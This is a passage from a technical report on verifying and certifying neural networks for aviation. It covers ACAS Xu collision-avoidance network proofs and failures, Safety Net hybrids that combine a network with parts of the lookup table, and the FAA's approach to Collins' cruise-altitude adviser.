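The final networks were slightly better than the table on near-collisions, though they still reversed more often (3.14%). If all the encounters counted equally, the totals would be 1,451 near-collisions against 1,472, a difference that could easily be chance. Both corrections made the networks behave more like the table, so in this case greater fidelity improved safety. The researchers also found the faults by comparing the networks with the table.

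### What Reluplex proved

Simulations can miss rare failures, so researchers also tried to prove that the networks behave sensibly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that takes a region of inputs and an output that should never occur there, then searches for an input that produces it. If the tool shows that no such input exists, the proof covers the whole region, including points between those in the table.

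Each network that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 ReLUs, units that are either on or off. If every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear inequalities, can determine whether the property being checked holds. Reluplex avoids trying every combination of states by temporarily allowing units to violate their on/off rule, then repairing them one at a time. It considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only if the unit repeatedly needs repair. In the study, doing this for about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

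They checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, failed on 35 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
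| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
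| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away, different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

For property 2, the fault was in the requirement. Katz and colleagues decided that these failures were acceptable because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, the tool found an input on which the network was inconsistent with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They also warn that the tool uses rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed.

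Property 3 shows that such a proof can mean little for safety. It covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks ever responds to this situation with "clear of conflict". But at those speeds the gap closes by at least 1,940 feet per second, so the two meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by about 20 feet in that time. If they are at the same altitude, a near-collision happens even though the network gives the required advisory.

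The network could have prevented it only by giving suitable advice much earlier and continuing to do so as the aircraft moved. Julian and Kochenderfer call the Reluplex properties "sanity checks" for this reason. The analysis has to include how the aircraft respond, as with the accumulation formula.

### Proofs about whole encounters

Because some of the real systems were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer produced such proofs for two simplified, open-source ones: VerticalCAS, which resembles an early ACAS Xa, and HorizontalCAS, which resembles an early ACAS Xu. They divided the possible states into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the network could issue in each cell. They then used the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could be in one second later. They repeated this until a near-collision became reachable or the set of reachable cells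 stopped changing. The method includes some movements that can't happen, so an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm, but a "safe" result is reliable under the assumptions.

They proved both systems safe under restricted conditions. VerticalCAS avoided every near-collision with an intruder in level flight, even when the aircraft's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed when the difference could reach 6. It also failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, because the network could keep reversing its advice in response to a pilot who was still following the previous instruction. The proof succeeded again with a rule against repeated reversals.

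HorizontalCAS was harder to prove safe. The researchers fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and the calculation used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. With exact turns and an intruder flying straight, the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. When the turns were slightly less exact, the proof failed until the researchers recomputed the table with a smaller penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. They could not prove safety when the two speeds were equal, or when position measurements could be wrong by 5%.

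The VerticalCAS network gave the same advisory as its table 94.9% of the time, and the HorizontalCAS network 97.9%. The proofs didn't need the tables, because they are about whether the aircraft can collide. So a regulator could accept a proof like this without a bound on the approximation error, provided the assumptions about pilots, sensors and intruders were realistic. That is a demanding condition, since the HorizontalCAS proof quickly failed when the researchers relaxed those assumptions.

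In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten test encounters for the ACAS Xu networks, including a head-on approach and two tail chases. They tracked every position the aircraft could reach from a small set of starting states. This is more informative than a single simulation, but it leaves out most of the encounters the system might face.

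### Collisions in the early prototype

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a proof for the full range of speeds and approach angles. They added a step that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before each run of the network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one.

They then worked backwards from every possible near-collision. For each state that could have come one second earlier, they checked whether the network would have issued the advisory that led to the near-collision. If it would, they went back another second. If a chain of these states reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, they had found an encounter that began safely and ended in a near-collision. If no chain got that far, the rounded system was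 safe.

The assumptions made the networks' task easier. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. A proof of safety under these assumptions would leave much unproven about real flights, but a near-collision under them is more serious because the system has failed in easy conditions.

The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened. In one, the aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back, and the two came within 254 feet of each other. In another, the networks commanded a turn as soon as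 the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the speeds and proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The lower limit is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise, so the proof excludes most of the aircraft that would use the system. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision with the original networks. The proof also checks separation only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can together cover more than 2,000 feet between checks.

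In random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would contain none. All the same-altitude failures in 150 million random encounters involved intruders faster than 927 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure with an intruder at 390 feet per second.

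Bak and Tran don't report running the original table in these encounters, so their results can't show whether the networks copied a flaw in the table or the approximation introduced the danger. If the original table succeeds in these encounters, comparing it with the networks could have caught the problem.

The 60,760-foot limit comes from the data used to train the networks, so the table probably had it too and might also have turned the slow aircraft too late. The encounter with the 390-foot-per-second intruder looks more like a network problem. A few seconds before the near-collision, the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, where its value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but a network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of the scale. The advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" at that moment, and Bak and Tran suspect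 the jump was the cause. Running the table from the same starting states would show whether it also fails in each case.

Whatever the cause, the networks were unsafe in these encounters. They may still reduce near-collisions overall, as the earlier simulations suggest, because an average over likely encounters can improve even if the system causes a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

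### How far the original logic was verified

Researchers had checked part of the ACAS X logic with formal proofs, though not the turn table that the networks copied. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied the climb and descend advisories for airliners. For each advisory, they worked out where an intruder could be without any risk of a near-collision. For example, if the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the pilot accelerates upwards until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest permitted climb traces a curve, and the aircraft stays on or above it if the pilot complies. An intruder that stays far enough below the curve is therefore safe. The researchers proved these regions correct with theorem-proving software, assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant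 speed.

They compared the regions with the advisories in a July 2014 version of the table, for 4,461,600 head-on situations. The advisory did not meet the safety condition in 44,306 of them, about 1%. In 11,524 of these, no advisory could have helped because the intruder was already too close, but a safe advisory existed in the other 32,782.

In one example, the aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft passes well above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and a pilot who levels off in response nearly collides with the intruder.

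The comparison looked only at the first advisory, which ACAS X can later strengthen or reverse, so it doesn't show that 1% of the advisories cause collisions. The system is also designed to wait in some cases to avoid an unnecessary alert. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, extended the comparison to a newer version of the table and again found both provably safe parts and possible near-collisions. They reported the problems to the ACAS X developers. The analysis left out turns, sensor errors and the adjustments the system makes to its scores in flight.

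*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) applied a later version of these safety conditions to VerticalCAS networks. An advisory passed if the system could still avoid a near-collision by strengthening or reversing it a second later. Reluplex found 3,957 violations in 42,032 searches. Some revealed real problems, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory when a collision was imminent. Others arose because the condition required the network to switch between climbing and descending at one exact point, which Julian and colleagues don't expect any network to manage in all situations. An applicant who proposes a safety property therefore has to show both that the property is reasonable and that the network satisfies it.

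The ACAS Xu standard, which RTCA and EUROCAE issued in 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275, uses lookup tables. The near-collisions that Bak and Tran found are therefore failures of an experimental replacement for an early prototype, and don't show that the standardised system is unsafe. A manufacturer that wanted to use neural networks would still have to justify the substitution, whether the networks worked alone or alongside part of the table.

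## Combining a neural network with part of the original table

A regulator who treats the collision-avoidance table as the specification can't accept a network that is only usually right. No network has matched the table in every state on its own, so engineers have tried storing a network together with the table's entries for the states the network gets wrong. They call this combination a Safety Net.

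In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, de Grancey and colleagues proposed such a design for ACAS Xu. They objected that the ten properties Katz and colleagues had checked with Reluplex were not explicitly linked to the collision-avoidance standard, and that proving a few local properties is not enough for certification. A network could satisfy all ten and still issue wrong advisories in states they don't cover. Damour and colleagues used the table's decisions as the requirements because the table is part of the standard.

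The properties can also conflict with the table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested the properties on five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory. Two tables break the rule that a nearby intruder approaching from the left calls for a strong right turn. Two break the rule against strong turns when vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues had checked each of these rules on only one network, so the results don't contradict theirs. But a replacement that followed both rules after every previous advisory would have to differ from the table, and someone would need to decide which was right.

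### Checking the network box by box

The table has entries only at grid points, while a real encounter usually falls between them. Damour and colleagues therefore divided the space of inputs into boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, they collected the table's advisories at the corners and used verification tools to find every advisory the network could issue inside it. A box passes if all the network's possible advisories are among those collected at its corners.

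If every corner of a box is "weak left", the network must output "weak left" throughout the box. If some corners are "weak left" and others are "clear of conflict", the network may output either one at any point inside, but the box fails if the network outputs "strong right" anywhere in it.

A fast tool called DeepPoly checked the boxes first, taking about 15 minutes per design. It overestimates the range of possible outputs, so it can prove that a box passes but not that it fails. Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, then checked the undecided boxes, which took another 48 to 63 hours. The difficult boxes were mostly in areas where the system orders a turn.

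The developer stores the failed boxes with their table entries. In flight, a check module tests whether the current state is in one of the stored boxes. If it is, the system uses the table's entry. Otherwise, it runs the network. The check module and the stored entries are conventional software, so the existing standards apply to them.

To limit the work, the researchers fixed the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only encounters where the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes, compared with about 36.8 million for every combination of speeds. They argued that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, because the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies slower, so the proof would carry over to most other encounters. This claim needs its own proof, since many of the near-collisions that Bak and Tran later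 found involved a slow aircraft and a much faster intruder.

Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Agreement was worse at short range, where it matters most. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% are, and most of the rest are strong turns.

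In the same account, the networks take up 122 and 218 megabytes, and the stored part of the table only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The network sizes are puzzling because a network with six hidden layers of 50 units, one of the designs Damour and colleagues describe, has about 13,300 parameters and takes up about 53 kilobytes, less than 1/2,000 of 122 megabytes. The researchers didn't publish enough detail for anyone else to explain the difference.

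The system's outputs can differ from the table's, although Damour and colleagues claimed they would be exactly the same. In 87% of the boxes the table has only one advisory, so a network that passes must match it. The other 13% allow more than one advisory. The network may differ from the table even at a grid point, if every box touching that point allows the other advisory. Such differences are probably harmless where two advisories have nearly equal scores. But if a box has both "strong left" and "strong right" at its corners, the network could switch between opposite turns as the aircraft crosses it.

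### The safety case and an objection to it

Damour and colleagues also wrote a safety case for the hybrid. Its 120 elements are claims, the reasoning and evidence behind them, and "defeaters", circumstances that could make a claim false. The central argument is that the authorities have recognized the standard containing the table, so the table's decisions define correct behavior. The box checks find every region where the network might depart from those decisions, and the software uses the table there instead.

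The researchers acknowledge that agreement with standardised data may not be enough to show that the product complies. Nobody can trace a network's parts to requirements, so a regulator may want more assurance that the engineers proved the right properties and didn't miss any. The researchers' answer is to simulate the hybrid and the original table in the same encounters and compare how the aircraft behave.

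Those simulations could expose a mistake in the box checks or the switching software. They are much less useful for finding faults in the table, because the hybrid would have the same faults. For example, a perfect copy of the climb-and-descend table that Jeannin and colleagues checked would repeat every questionable advisory they found.

The best reply is that the regulator accepted the table's faults when it accepted the table. The argument then shows only that the substitution adds no new faults. This doesn't prove the system is safe, but it is roughly what a manufacturer needs if the only change is how the computer stores the decisions.

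In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, adapted the argument to a draft industry standard for machine learning. They warn that they interpreted the draft themselves and that the final standard might require changes.

### Checking every grid point

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published the first open-source Safety Nets, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. This method used no boxes or verification tools.

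| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte.)

The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data because they wanted the networks to memorise it. This would normally be a serious mistake, since a network that memorises its training examples can fail on new ones. Here, the system rounds each live measurement to the nearest grid point, so the network never receives an input that the researchers haven't checked.

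Running the network on every point also avoids relying on a complicated verification tool. On a desktop processor, the hybrids took about 20 and 46 microseconds per decision. At the slower speed, checking all 38.6 million points would take roughly half an hour. An applicant should repeat the check on the flight computer, since different hardware can round calculations differently and change the choice between two nearly equal outputs.

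Under this scheme, even a very inaccurate network passes. If the network is right at 99% of the points, the developer stores the other 1%. If it always outputs "clear of conflict", the developer stores every state that needs a turn. If it is always wrong, the developer stores the whole table. Christensen and colleagues accept this, and say that the choice of network affects only the resources needed to meet the requirements. They argue that the design satisfies the European regulator's objectives on generalization because every grid point is tested.

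### Whether the network saves any memory

If the network adds nothing to the guarantee, the reason to include it is to save memory, which it doesn't do in these two systems. One byte is more than enough to record the best advisory, so a plain list of HorizontalCAS advisories would take 40 × 53,792 bytes, or about 2.1 MiB, which is less than the networks alone. The VerticalCAS list would take about 35 MiB, while the hybrid takes 222.83 MiB.

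The plain list is smaller because an entry's place in the list identifies the state, whereas the hybrid has to store each exception's coordinates as well as its answer. In VerticalCAS, an exception takes about 280 bytes, so the exceptions need more room than the whole list once the network is wrong at more than 1 point in 280. The VerticalCAS networks are wrong at about 1 point in 45.

The researchers estimate that their suggested 17-byte format would shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid considerably, to about 20 MiB. But half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories, and storing each advisory that way would reduce the plain list to about 17 MiB.

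Christensen and colleagues report that the hybrid reduces storage by almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS. Both figures are relative to the 4 gigabytes needed for the real system, which covers many more states and stores a score for every advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer put the VerticalCAS score table at 1.22 gigabytes, so the hybrid is only about five times smaller than the table it replaces. Discarding the scores accounts for all of that saving, since a plain list of advisories without scores would be smaller than the hybrid.

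Boniol and colleagues compressed the larger ACAS Xu tables exactly, without a network. They wrote each state as 30 binary digits and built a diagram that checks one digit at a time until it reaches an advisory. If two paths through the diagram lead to the same remaining checks and advisories, the diagram stores that part only once. Large regions of the table share an advisory, so most of it can be merged this way. Changing the order of the checks also reduced the diagram's size, in one case from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

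Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. The 944 megabytes include the scores, and the researchers suggest about 94 megabytes as a fairer comparison. They turned the diagrams into ordinary C code and checked it against every table entry. On a desktop computer, the code averaged 0.45 microseconds per decision, compared with 1.58 for the networks.

They also compared five of the earlier ACAS Xu networks with these tables. The networks matched 92–99% of the states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57–70% of those that needed a turn. I'd expect

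 some of that gap to come from different versions of the table, because the networks imitated an early prototype with 120 million states in all, while these five tables have nearly 90 million each.

### Why the right advisory may not be enough

The diagrams and the DLR hybrids keep only the best advisory for each state. That isn't enough when there are several intruders, and Julian and colleagues say ACAS Xu must cope with as many as 30. One method of handling them adds up each advisory's scores over all the intruders and picks the advisory with the highest total.

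Suppose the table scores a left turn at 10 and a right turn at 9 for one intruder, and a left turn at 2 and a right turn at 6 for another. The totals are 12 for left and 15 for right, so the aircraft turns right. Now suppose a network gives 20 instead of 10 for the first score and matches the table on the other three. It still picks the table's advisory for each intruder separately, but the totals are now 22 for left and 15 for right, so the aircraft turns left.

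The networks of Damour and colleagues estimate scores, but the box checks cover only which advisory comes out best. A guarantee for several intruders would need a bound on the error in each score. If each score is within ε of the table's, a total over n intruders can be off by nε, so the best advisory is sure to stay best only if its total leads by more than 2nε, or 60ε with 30 intruders. Exact compression hasn't solved this problem either. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding scores to their diagrams would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger.

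### What happens between grid points

Christensen and colleagues say that the original tables interpolate, meaning that they blend the scores of the surrounding grid points, and that rounding to the nearest point departs from this. This seems to be wrong for the ACAS Xu turn table. Julian and colleagues say that it uses the nearest point, as do Boniol and colleagues.

How much the guarantee covers depends on how the approved system handles inputs between grid points. If it rounds them in the same way as the hybrid, agreement at every grid point means agreement everywhere. If it interpolates, the two can disagree between points, and the check doesn't limit how often. A regulator therefore needs to know the lookup rule as well as the contents of the table. Under either rule, agreement with a table can't establish the "100% reliability" that DLR (2024) advertised for an earlier version of the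 hybrid.

Rounding can also place the intruder thousands of feet from its true position. HorizontalCAS has grid points at 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so the hybrid treats an intruder at 43,900 feet as if it were at 40,000. The grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding the bearing can shift the intruder sideways by about 3,100 feet at that distance. A hybrid that rounds also loses the smooth response that seemed to help the network in the 2016 simulations, while the box method keeps some of it.

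In return, rounding leaves the network with a finite number of possible inputs, which made Bak and Tran's backward search possible. A developer could run the same kind of search on the hybrid to look for encounters that end in a near-collision. Any failures it found would usually come from the original table.

### Larger systems and other uses

HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are much smaller than the systems in the standards. HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds up to about 1,013 feet per second. It also covers ranges only up to 56,000 feet, instead of about 85,000. VerticalCAS covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the design maximum is 10,000.

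Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full ACAS Xu range at a similar spacing would require about 1.2 billion states per network, roughly 22,000 times the current number. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used are coarser, with about 9 million states for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, but that is still 167 times the current number. Nobody has built the DLR hybrid at either size, so its reported 4.76 MiB is weak evidence of how large a certified product would be.

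The method could work for other functions with a finite reference and few inputs. With 40 grid values per input, three inputs give 64,000 states and six give 4.1 billion. At 20 microseconds per state, one processor could check every state in about 23 hours for six inputs, 38 days for seven and just over four years for eight. More processors help, but each extra input multiplies the work by 40. An algorithm that depends on a long history of measurements quickly has too many states to check. ACAS Xu avoids this because the only history it uses is its previous advisory.

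Cofer (2023) lists other aviation uses of machine learning, including fuel measurement, choosing the best flight level, inspecting for visible defects and landing by camera. The camera functions are poor candidates for this approach because no table lists the right answer for every image. Fuel measurement and flight-level advice are more promising if an algorithm already computes the answer from a few numbers. A developer could run that algorithm on a grid and store the results, but the algorithm would remain the specification. The developer would then need a separate argument, such as a Lipschitz bound, to show that the network agrees with the algorithm between grid points.

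Where there is no finite table to compare the network with, engineers can instead check that its actions stay within a set already proved safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer develop such a method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, and it can cover unlimited periods of operation. The network can differ from an older controller as long as its actions stay within the safe set, but the proof depends on an accurate mathematical model of the aircraft or vehicle.

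## The FAA and a neural network that recommends cruise altitude

An airliner's most efficient altitude generally rises during a flight, because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, suggests a suitable altitude to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network. The network only gives advice, which pilots can ignore.

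Collins therefore developed the function at design assurance level D, where a failure would have only a minor effect. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel, "We started small" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins wanted to find out whether a neural network could get through certification, and the function offered pilots nothing new.

### What Collins and the FAA agreed

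FAA regulations require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. They apply to neural networks as they do to other software, but the usual methods of showing compliance don't fit. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA chose to work out suitable methods project by project before writing general guidance. It does this through issue papers, which describe an unusual certification problem on a particular project and record how the FAA and the applicant agree to resolve it.

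Collins began with a white paper that, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain (the conditions under which it is supposed to work). It also explained how Collins had collected the data and trained the network, and gave test results for accuracy and reliability. Ford said the company worked with the FAA for more than a year. The FAA then approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which establishes how this kind of evidence can show compliance. It covers several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network is a small part of a larger system, it got no relief from the normal requirements.

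This agreement establishes which evidence will count, but a manufacturer still has to produce that evidence for an actual product, obtain the FAA's authorization for the equipment, and get approval to install it in an aircraft. There appears to be no public report that equipment containing the network has passed these steps or entered service. So far, the project has demonstrated only that the FAA and an applicant can agree on what to test. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, go further and conclude that it demonstrated that regulators can certify new machine learning algorithms under existing processes.

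The agreement also doesn't automatically help the next applicant. The FAA planned to publish position papers in early 2026 that would generalize from several projects, followed by advisory circulars, for which it gave no date. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, so the agency may have already issued the papers or may have been running late.

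### Six characteristics of the finished network

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to measure in a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for cruise altitude | Kind of evidence |
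|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data used to build the model | The network gives 36,400 feet where the algorithm gave 36,000 | Comparison |
| Behavior | What the model outputs inside and outside its operational design domain | The altitude it suggests if someone enters an impossibly high weight | Behavioral |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | An average difference of 150 feet from the algorithm on new flights | Comparison |
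| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that at least 99% of suggestions are within 500 feet of the algorithm's | Comparison here, because it describes an error relative to the algorithm |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | An extra 100 pounds of weight moves the suggestion by 20 feet, or by 2,000 | Behavioral |
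| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The data include heavy aircraft in hot air, as well as each condition separately | Neither, because it describes the data |

A network can do well on precision but badly on expected error. If it is within 50 feet of the algorithm on the flights used to build it but 1,500 feet off on new ones, it has probably memorized its examples.

By the 3/n rule, 300 flights without a miss give 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of suggestions would miss, and 3,000 flights lower that limit to about 0.1%. This assumes the flights are independent and typical of later use.

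An engineer can measure the network's sensitivity without the original algorithm, but may need the algorithm to interpret the result. Aircraft usually cruise at set levels 1,000 or 2,000 feet apart, so a system that recommends one of these levels has to jump from one to the next at some aircraft weight. The algorithm, or a separate fuel calculation, can show whether the network jumps at the right weight.

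The FAA defines a model's behavior as intended when the input is inside the operational design domain and unintended when the input is outside it. A terrible altitude recommendation on an ordinary flight would therefore count as an error but not as unintended behavior. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses the term more broadly, to include failures on ordinary inputs that fall between the training examples. Under the FAA's definition, an applicant could prevent most unintended behavior with a simple check that rejects inputs outside the permitted ranges, but that check would not prevent the failures Cofer describes.

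None of the six evaluates whether the advice saves fuel. A safety regulator can reasonably leave that to the airlines. It should care more about whether the network ever recommends an altitude too high for the aircraft's weight. Engineers can test that against the aircraft's known performance limits without using the algorithm.

### Whether to judge the network or how engineers built it

The FAA's interest in these characteristics is related to its objection that ED-324/ARP6983, a draft international standard, concentrates too much on development. The objection has a sound basis, because once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network is a mathematical function that engineers can examine directly. Two companies could follow the same well-documented process and end up with one good network and one bad one. Engineers could tell them apart by measuring the networks, even if the paperwork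 looked identical.

But some important facts about a network can't be learned by examining the network. The expected error means little if the test flights were also in the training data, and only a record of the development process can show that they weren't. Checking that the data was complete also requires looking at how the network was developed. So applying the FAA's own list requires some evidence about process, and the disagreement is mostly over how much weight to give that evidence.

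Ford argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, whatever technology implements it. He said pilots don't care whether a function is a neural network as long as it works and alerts them when it fails. AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, similarly opposes higher safety requirements for machine learning than for conventional systems with the same risk in its *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation*.

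A bad altitude does the same harm whatever computed it, but the same safety target can call for different evidence. DO-178C requires structural coverage analysis for conventional software at levels A to C, so regulators don't judge that software by its behavior alone. If they judged a neural network only by its behavior, they would ask less of it at level A than of conventional software at the same level.

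Ford's approach fits level D much better, because the existing rules for that level already work roughly that way. Cofer describes level D software as a black box that developers test against its requirements, with very little attention to the implementation and none to unintended functions. Ford saw no need to reinvent assurance, but the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

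### How much a low-stakes case can show

Dmitriev and colleagues made a theoretical argument for level D, and the Collins project adds a real case in which a regulator agreed. The project doesn't help with traceability or structural coverage at higher levels.

The cruise network also needs far less testing than a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. If the FAA could tolerate one bad cruise suggestion per thousand hours, about 3,000 hours without one would be enough, while the more critical function would need three billion hours without a failure. A test program adequate for the cruise network would therefore provide almost no evidence about a landing system.

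The FAA doesn't claim otherwise. It plans to gain experience where failures do little harm and then move to more critical functions. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) describes this as going from specific projects to generalized understanding. The FAA and its applicants can learn a lot from a cruise adviser about defining an operational design domain or documenting training data. In 2024 the agency thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years, given focused research. But even a hundred successful level D projects wouldn't produce those methods if none of them had to rule out rare failures.

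Regulators could learn more from the cruise function than level D requires, because the function is simple as well as low-stakes. Cofer treats these as separate advantages. He suggests that neural networks might be acceptable even at level A if they have only a few well-defined numerical inputs. The developer would need a rigorous training process and would have to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behavior, using formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing.

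Collins has a method that could provide such a proof. According to the software company MathWorks, it divides a network's inputs into regions and tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. If this succeeded over the cruise function's whole domain, it would give a worst-case bound. That would be much better evidence that neural networks can perform simple critical functions than the level D agreement is. It still wouldn't help much with cameras, since Cofer expects complex networks can't yet meet the same objectives.

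### Arguing from the Overarching Properties

The FAA is considering the Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) as a route to approval for software that the existing standards don't fit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a hypothetical camera system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's center line after touchdown. The FAA published the report, but researchers at GE companies wrote it, and it is not FAA policy.

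The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds a neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the center line and the angle it is pointing. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assigned the system to level A because an error could send the aircraft off the runway.

To argue for intent, the developer must show that the requirements capture what the people involved want and that the training data suit the conditions the aircraft will meet. The developer must then argue for correctness by showing that the network meets those requirements. The researchers insist that this be tested on data the training team has not seen.

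Innocuity is harder, because nobody can identify the parts of a neural network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to an accident, then require protection against each, either in the network's own requirements or elsewhere in the aircraft. For example, the flight computer must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

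That protection works only if the networks make different mistakes. The researchers used an existing open-source network, trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway from a camera on one aircraft's right wing. Its error score on test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. The score combines squared errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't show how far off center the aircraft would be. If all three units used this network, they could make similar errors at night and agree on a wrong position, and the computer wouldn't announce anything.

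Even a correct warning doesn't control the aircraft. In one of the study's two scenarios, no human can take over, so the system would also need a safe action to take after the warning. Paul and colleagues present the three units as a simple illustration, and a real design would need to do more.

The argument for innocuity also covers only the failures on the list, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list complete. An engineer listing possible failures of the collision-avoidance networks could easily have left out the jump in bearing that Bak and Tran suspected of causing one near-collision.

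Collins could more easily argue that the cruise network has the same three properties. Close agreement with the original algorithm would support correctness. For intent, Collins would have to show separately that the algorithm gives pilots the advice they need. The argument for innocuity could rely largely on a few lines of conventional code that reject any altitude the aircraft can't safely hold. The runway system has no such simple check, because a position that is wrong by several meters can look plausible.

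The Overarching Properties give an applicant a way to organize evidence, but they don't determine how much is enough. Paul and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of tests and tools to the developer. Engineers already estimate how likely a conventional sensor is to fail, but Paul and colleagues leave open how to do this for a neural network. Without that estimate for the runway networks, safety assessors can't establish how often two or three of them would be wrong at the same time.

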